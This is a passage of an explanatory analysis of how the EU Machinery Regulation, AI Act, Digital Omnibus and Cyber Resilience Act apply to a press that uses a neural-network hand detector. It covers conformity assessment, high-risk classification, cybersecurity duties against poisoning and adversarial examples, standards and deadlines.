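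Section 1.2.1 also requires that errors in the control system's logic do not lead to hazardous situations. Taken literally, this would rule out a neural network as the only protection, because even a good one sometimes fails to detect a hand. Annex III recognises that the state of the art may not allow some objectives to be met, and in that case requires the manufacturer to come as close to them as possible. An assessor could still object that a light curtain would come closer to the objective than a neural network.

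Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could be hazardous, including while the machine is learning. The manufacturer must also enable a log of interventions and safety software versions that covers five years after each upload.

Machines with "self-evolving" behaviour that can operate with varying levels of autonomy must also stay within their defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct them at all times. The machines must record data on safety-related decisions and keep it for a year, but the Regulation does not specify which data. If the press ran day and night at 30 images a second, storing a four-byte score for each image would take up about 4 gigabytes a year, but the scores alone would not show whether a hand was under the press. Storing the images themselves, at 50 kilobytes each, would take up about 47 terabytes a year.

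### When an outside body must assess the machine

Manufacturers assess most machines themselves, sign a declaration of conformity and affix the CE marking. For the categories in Part A of Annex I, they must involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has approved to assess products. The body examines a specimen of the machine, assesses the manufacturer's quality system or checks each machine. For the categories in Part B, manufacturers may assess machines themselves only if they follow harmonised standards, or equivalent specifications from the European Commission, that are specific to the category and cover all the relevant requirements.

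Part A includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". It also includes machines with such systems built in, but the notified body assesses only those systems. Part B includes most hand-loaded presses for cold metal and devices that detect people. An industrial robot arm is in neither part. The assessment procedure therefore depends on whether a frozen network counts as self-evolving.

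| Product with a frozen network | If the network counts as self-evolving | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Press with a built-in hand detector | Notified body for the detector; Part B rules for the press | Part B: notified body unless harmonised standards cover everything |
| Person detector sold separately | Notified body | Part B: notified body unless harmonised standards cover everything |
| Robot arm with a built-in person detector | Notified body for the detector | The manufacturer assesses the robot itself |

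The answer makes little difference to the press manufacturer, who needs a notified body either way until there is a harmonised standard for learned hand detectors. For the robot arm, the answer determines whether anyone outside the company has to examine the detector.

### Whether a frozen network is self-evolving

The Machinery Regulation does not define self-evolving behaviour. *Self-evolving behaviour in machinery* (Intertek, 2025) favours a "capability-based" reading, under which a system's ability to adapt matters more than when it learns. A model with fixed parameters may then count if its training lets it respond flexibly to new inputs. Intertek notes that most machine learning models in use have fixed parameters, so a reading that excluded them would leave most models in use outside Part A. Intertek sells testing and certification, so it has a commercial interest in the broader reading.

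The purpose of Part A supports Intertek's position. One reason for putting a category in Part A is uncertainty in existing risk assessment methods. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)202* (2021), which accompanied the original proposal, raised the concern that manufacturers might be unable to assess machine learning applications fully before selling them. That concern applies to the press even though its network is frozen, because the developers cannot specify every hand it has to detect.

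The wording favours the narrow reading, which excludes frozen networks. Something that evolves changes over time, but a frozen network always gives the same output for the same image. Annex III also requires the risk assessment to cover hazards from the "intended evolution" of self-evolving behaviour during the machine's life, and a frozen network has no such evolution. The 2021 proposal listed safety software "including AI systems", but legislators replaced that phrase with the present one. Responding flexibly to new inputs is a poor test of self-evolving behaviour, because even the fitted formula for a motor's temperature responds to currents that nobody measured, and few people would call it self-evolving.

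The narrow reading therefore seems more likely to be correct, but if an authority later disagrees, every robot arm that a manufacturer has sold on the basis of that reading will have gone through the wrong procedure. According to IBF Solutions, a company that specialises in CE marking, the Commission's guide to the Regulation is due in the fourth quarter of 2026, and the chapters already available are drafts that may still change. A manufacturer that has to decide earlier can avoid this risk by voluntarily involving a notified body, for example through a type examination of the detector.

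### High-risk status under the AI Act

Under Article 6(1) of the AI Act, an AI system is high-risk if it meets two conditions. It must be a product covered by the EU product laws listed in the Act, or a safety component of one, and that product must require a third-party conformity assessment. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026) emphasise that only some AI systems in regulated products meet both conditions.

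The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, changed the definition of a safety component in July 2026 (official text in Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A component now qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. A system used solely for non-safety purposes, such as improving performance, does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The network that adjusts the feed rate of the press would normally be exempt, but the manufacturer would have to examine whether the jams it could cause make it a safety component.

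The hand detector is a safety component under the AI Act but not under the Machinery Regulation, because the latter uses the term only for components sold separately.

The condition about third-party assessment is harder to apply to the press. The press belongs to Part B, where the manufacturer can sometimes avoid a notified body by following harmonised standards. According to a recital of the Omnibus, high-risk status does not remove this option, which suggests that a product can be high-risk even if its manufacturer uses the option. If the robot arm's frozen detector is not self-evolving, no law requires a third-party assessment of the arm, so the detector is not high-risk under Article 6(1). The outcome of the dispute over the Machinery Regulation can therefore also determine whether the AI Act's requirements apply to a machine.

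### What Article 15 requires

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. The provider must state the system's accuracy and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, for instance through redundancy. If it continues to learn after sale, its developers must reduce the risk that biased outputs influence its later training.

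The system must also resist attempts by unauthorised people to alter its use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control several kinds of attack:

- data poisoning, and tampering with pretrained components;
- adversarial examples;
- attacks on confidentiality, and attacks that exploit flaws in the model.

Article 15 sets no limits for any of this. The manufacturer of the press could state that the detector missed 10 hands in 30,000 test images, but would have to show in the risk assessment that this is good enough. The article also does not specify how much the manufacturer must do to prevent and detect poisoning. Since tests cannot rule out a backdoor, the evidence would have to be mainly records of who could change the data and how the team looked for tampering.

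### What the Omnibus changed for machinery

Before the Omnibus, the AI Act listed machinery in Section A of its Annex I, so a high-risk detector had to meet the requirements of both laws directly. The Omnibus moved machinery to Section B, so the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 15, no longer apply directly to machines. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, an analysis by a French occupational-risk body, concludes that a manufacturer in principle no longer needs a separate conformity assessment under the AI Act.

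The Commission must instead add requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules that it adopts under powers granted by a law. These acts must reflect Article 15 of the AI Act and the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on risk management and training data. They must also reflect the duties on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents.

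The delegated acts must apply by 2 August 2028, but the Omnibus sets no earlier deadline for adopting them. Parliament and the Council (the member states' governments) have two months to object and can extend this by another two. The Commission could therefore adopt the rules in April 2028 and still meet the deadline, leaving manufacturers only a few months to adapt. If it misses the deadline, Article 15 will have no effect on machinery until the rules apply, because neither law will apply the article's requirements to the press.

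### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, applies to most hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. Unlike the press, cars are largely exempt because they have their own cybersecurity rules, including UN Regulation No. 155.

The manufacturer must assess the press's cybersecurity risks and design it to address them. Based on that assessment, the press must have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when it goes on sale, have secure default settings, keep out unauthorised users, and protect the integrity of its programs, commands and data. The manufacturer must also list the software components, test security regularly, accept reports from people who find flaws, and correct vulnerabilities without delay. Security updates must normally be free and, where technically feasible, separate from updates that add functions.

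The Act's duties on vulnerabilities are easier to apply to a buffer overflow than to a flaw in a neural network. The Act defines an exploitable vulnerability as one that an adversary could use effectively under practical conditions. A published glove pattern that stops this model of press from detecting hands seems to fit that definition. Because retraining can take weeks, the manufacturer could first advise owners to install a light curtain.

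The manufacturer must deal with vulnerabilities throughout a support period that reflects how long people are likely to use the product. This period must be at least five years, unless the expected use is shorter. A press can stay in a factory for twenty years, so five years of support would be hard to justify. For a learned component, support also means keeping the training data, the provenance records and staff who can retrain the network.

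Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. These requirements also apply to products sold before the rest of the Act takes effect.

### Credit from one law to another

A high-risk AI system can satisfy the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act by meeting three conditions in Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act. The product must meet the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements, the manufacturer's procedures for handling vulnerabilities must do the same, and the declaration of conformity must demonstrate the level of protection that Article 15 requires. A manufacturer that signs its updates but has never considered poisoning or adversarial examples would struggle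 to meet the third condition. This route does not cover Article 15's accuracy and robustness requirements, so strong cybersecurity does not make up for a neural network that fails to detect dark gloves.

The Omnibus repeats this rule in the AI Act to make it more visible. But it also makes the rule less useful for machinery, because the rule refers to Article 15, which no longer applies directly to machinery. The manufacturer of the press will benefit only if the Commission includes a similar rule in the delegated acts.

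Under the Machinery Regulation, a certificate from a recognised EU cybersecurity certification scheme counts towards compliance with Sections 1.1.9 and 1.2.1, as far as the certificate covers them. Compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act does not automatically count, but the evidence will overlap, and the manufacturer can use the same test reports for both.

### Dates

| Date | What applies to the press |
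|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The Omnibus enters into force and moves machinery to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I |
| 11 September 2026 | Reporting duties under the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, including Sections 1.1.9 and 1.2.1 |
| 11 December 2027 | The remaining duties of the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 2 August 2028 | Latest date for the new AI requirements in the Machinery Regulation |

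The dates for the Cyber Resilience Act come from the law as adopted in 2024. The Omnibus postponed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems in products by one year from the original date of 2 August 2027.

For products that remain under the AI Act, a type of system already on the market before the new date can stay on sale until its design changes significantly. Whether machinery gets a similar exemption depends on the delegated acts. If it does, the Commission should clarify whether retraining a network to remove a weakness counts as a significant change. Otherwise, a manufacturer might leave a known weakness in place to keep the exemption.

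### Harmonised standards and what to use without them

A harmonised standard is a European standard that a recognised standards organisation has developed at the Commission's request. Once the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a product following the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. Manufacturers can use other methods, but must then show that those methods meet the requirements. Engineers respect IEC 62443 and the planned ISO/IEC 22440, but that alone does not create this presumption.

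The European electrical standards body CENELEC has been drafting prEN 50742 on protection against corruption ("pr" marks a draft). CENELEC and its sister organisation CEN have also been drafting prEN 18282 on cybersecurity for AI systems. IBF Solutions lists several published standards that it expects to serve the AI Act, but publication alone gives no presumption of conformity. Legislators gave the delay in preparing AI standards as one reason for postponing the AI Act's requirements.

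As of April 2026, the European Commission had not yet made its first decision to cite standards under the Machinery Regulation, according to its *Draft MEG meeting minutes* (2026), from a meeting of its machinery experts. *Machinery Expert Group (MEG)*, a report by CECE, the association of construction equipment manufacturers, adds that the Commission wants to carry over the vast majority of existing standards from the old Directive. Carrying them over will help with guards and emergency stops. But the old Directive had no section on corruption, so an older press standard is unlikely to cover Section 1.1.9. Because of that gap, even a press with an ordinary light curtain could need a notified body from January 2027 if its software is critical to safety.

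Until the standards exist, manufacturers still have to carry out a risk assessment. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises them to base it on current technical standards and, to avoid liability, to consider the state of science and technology as well. For the press, the relevant documents would include IEC 62443 for the development environment and updates, IEC TS 63074 for the control system, and ISO/IEC TR 5469 for the network. The manufacturer should also know the published research on adversarial examples and backdoors, since a court could ask why it had ignored a known attack.

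The Commission can also adopt common specifications where harmonised standards are missing, and these provide the same presumption of conformity. It may do so only if it has requested a standard without success and expects no suitable one within a reasonable period. For high-risk AI in machinery, the Omnibus lets manufacturers use the standards cited under the AI Act until the Machinery Regulation has its own AI standards.

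### Overlapping duties

Machine builders, including the German industry association VDMA, complained that they would have to meet similar requirements under several laws. For the press, each law requires its own kind of risk assessment, technical documentation and plan for dealing with problems after sale. Retention periods also differ, from at least six months for automatic logs under the AI Act to five years for software versions under the Machinery Regulation. Reconciling these documents might leave a small manufacturer less time to test the detector with more gloves.

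According to the Omnibus, the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act might overlap. But its recitals also justify the AI Act's requirements as complementing product law without duplicating it, and list unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness and vulnerability to attacks as risks specific to AI. Four problems with the press show how far the three laws differ.

| Problem | Machinery Regulation | Article 15 of the AI Act | Cyber Resilience Act |
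|---|---|---|---|
| The network misses dark gloves | General duties on risk assessment and control systems | Accuracy and robustness | Not covered |
| An attacker replaces the parameters | Protection against corruption, record of the change | Cybersecurity | Integrity, access control, updates |
| Somebody poisoned the training images | Not mentioned | Named explicitly | Named in a recital on risk assessment |
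| A patterned glove hides a hand | Foreseeable malicious attempts and misuse | Named explicitly | Adversarial attacks named in the same recital |

The three laws overlap most on replaced parameters, where one set of controls and one test report should be enough for all of them. For poisoned images, the AI Act adds a requirement that the Machinery Regulation lacks. Under the Machinery Regulation alone, a manufacturer could protect the finished press perfectly without checking who had access to the training data.

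The case for a single set of rules is therefore strong for procedures but weaker for technical requirements. Moving machinery to Section B can satisfy both sides if the delegated acts keep the specific duties on data, poisoning and adversarial examples, and fit them into the risk assessment machine builders already carry out. If the Commission reduced these duties to a general duty of cybersecurity, manufacturers would save little work, because they would still need to deal with these attacks under Section 1.2.1 and would have less guidance on what to look for.
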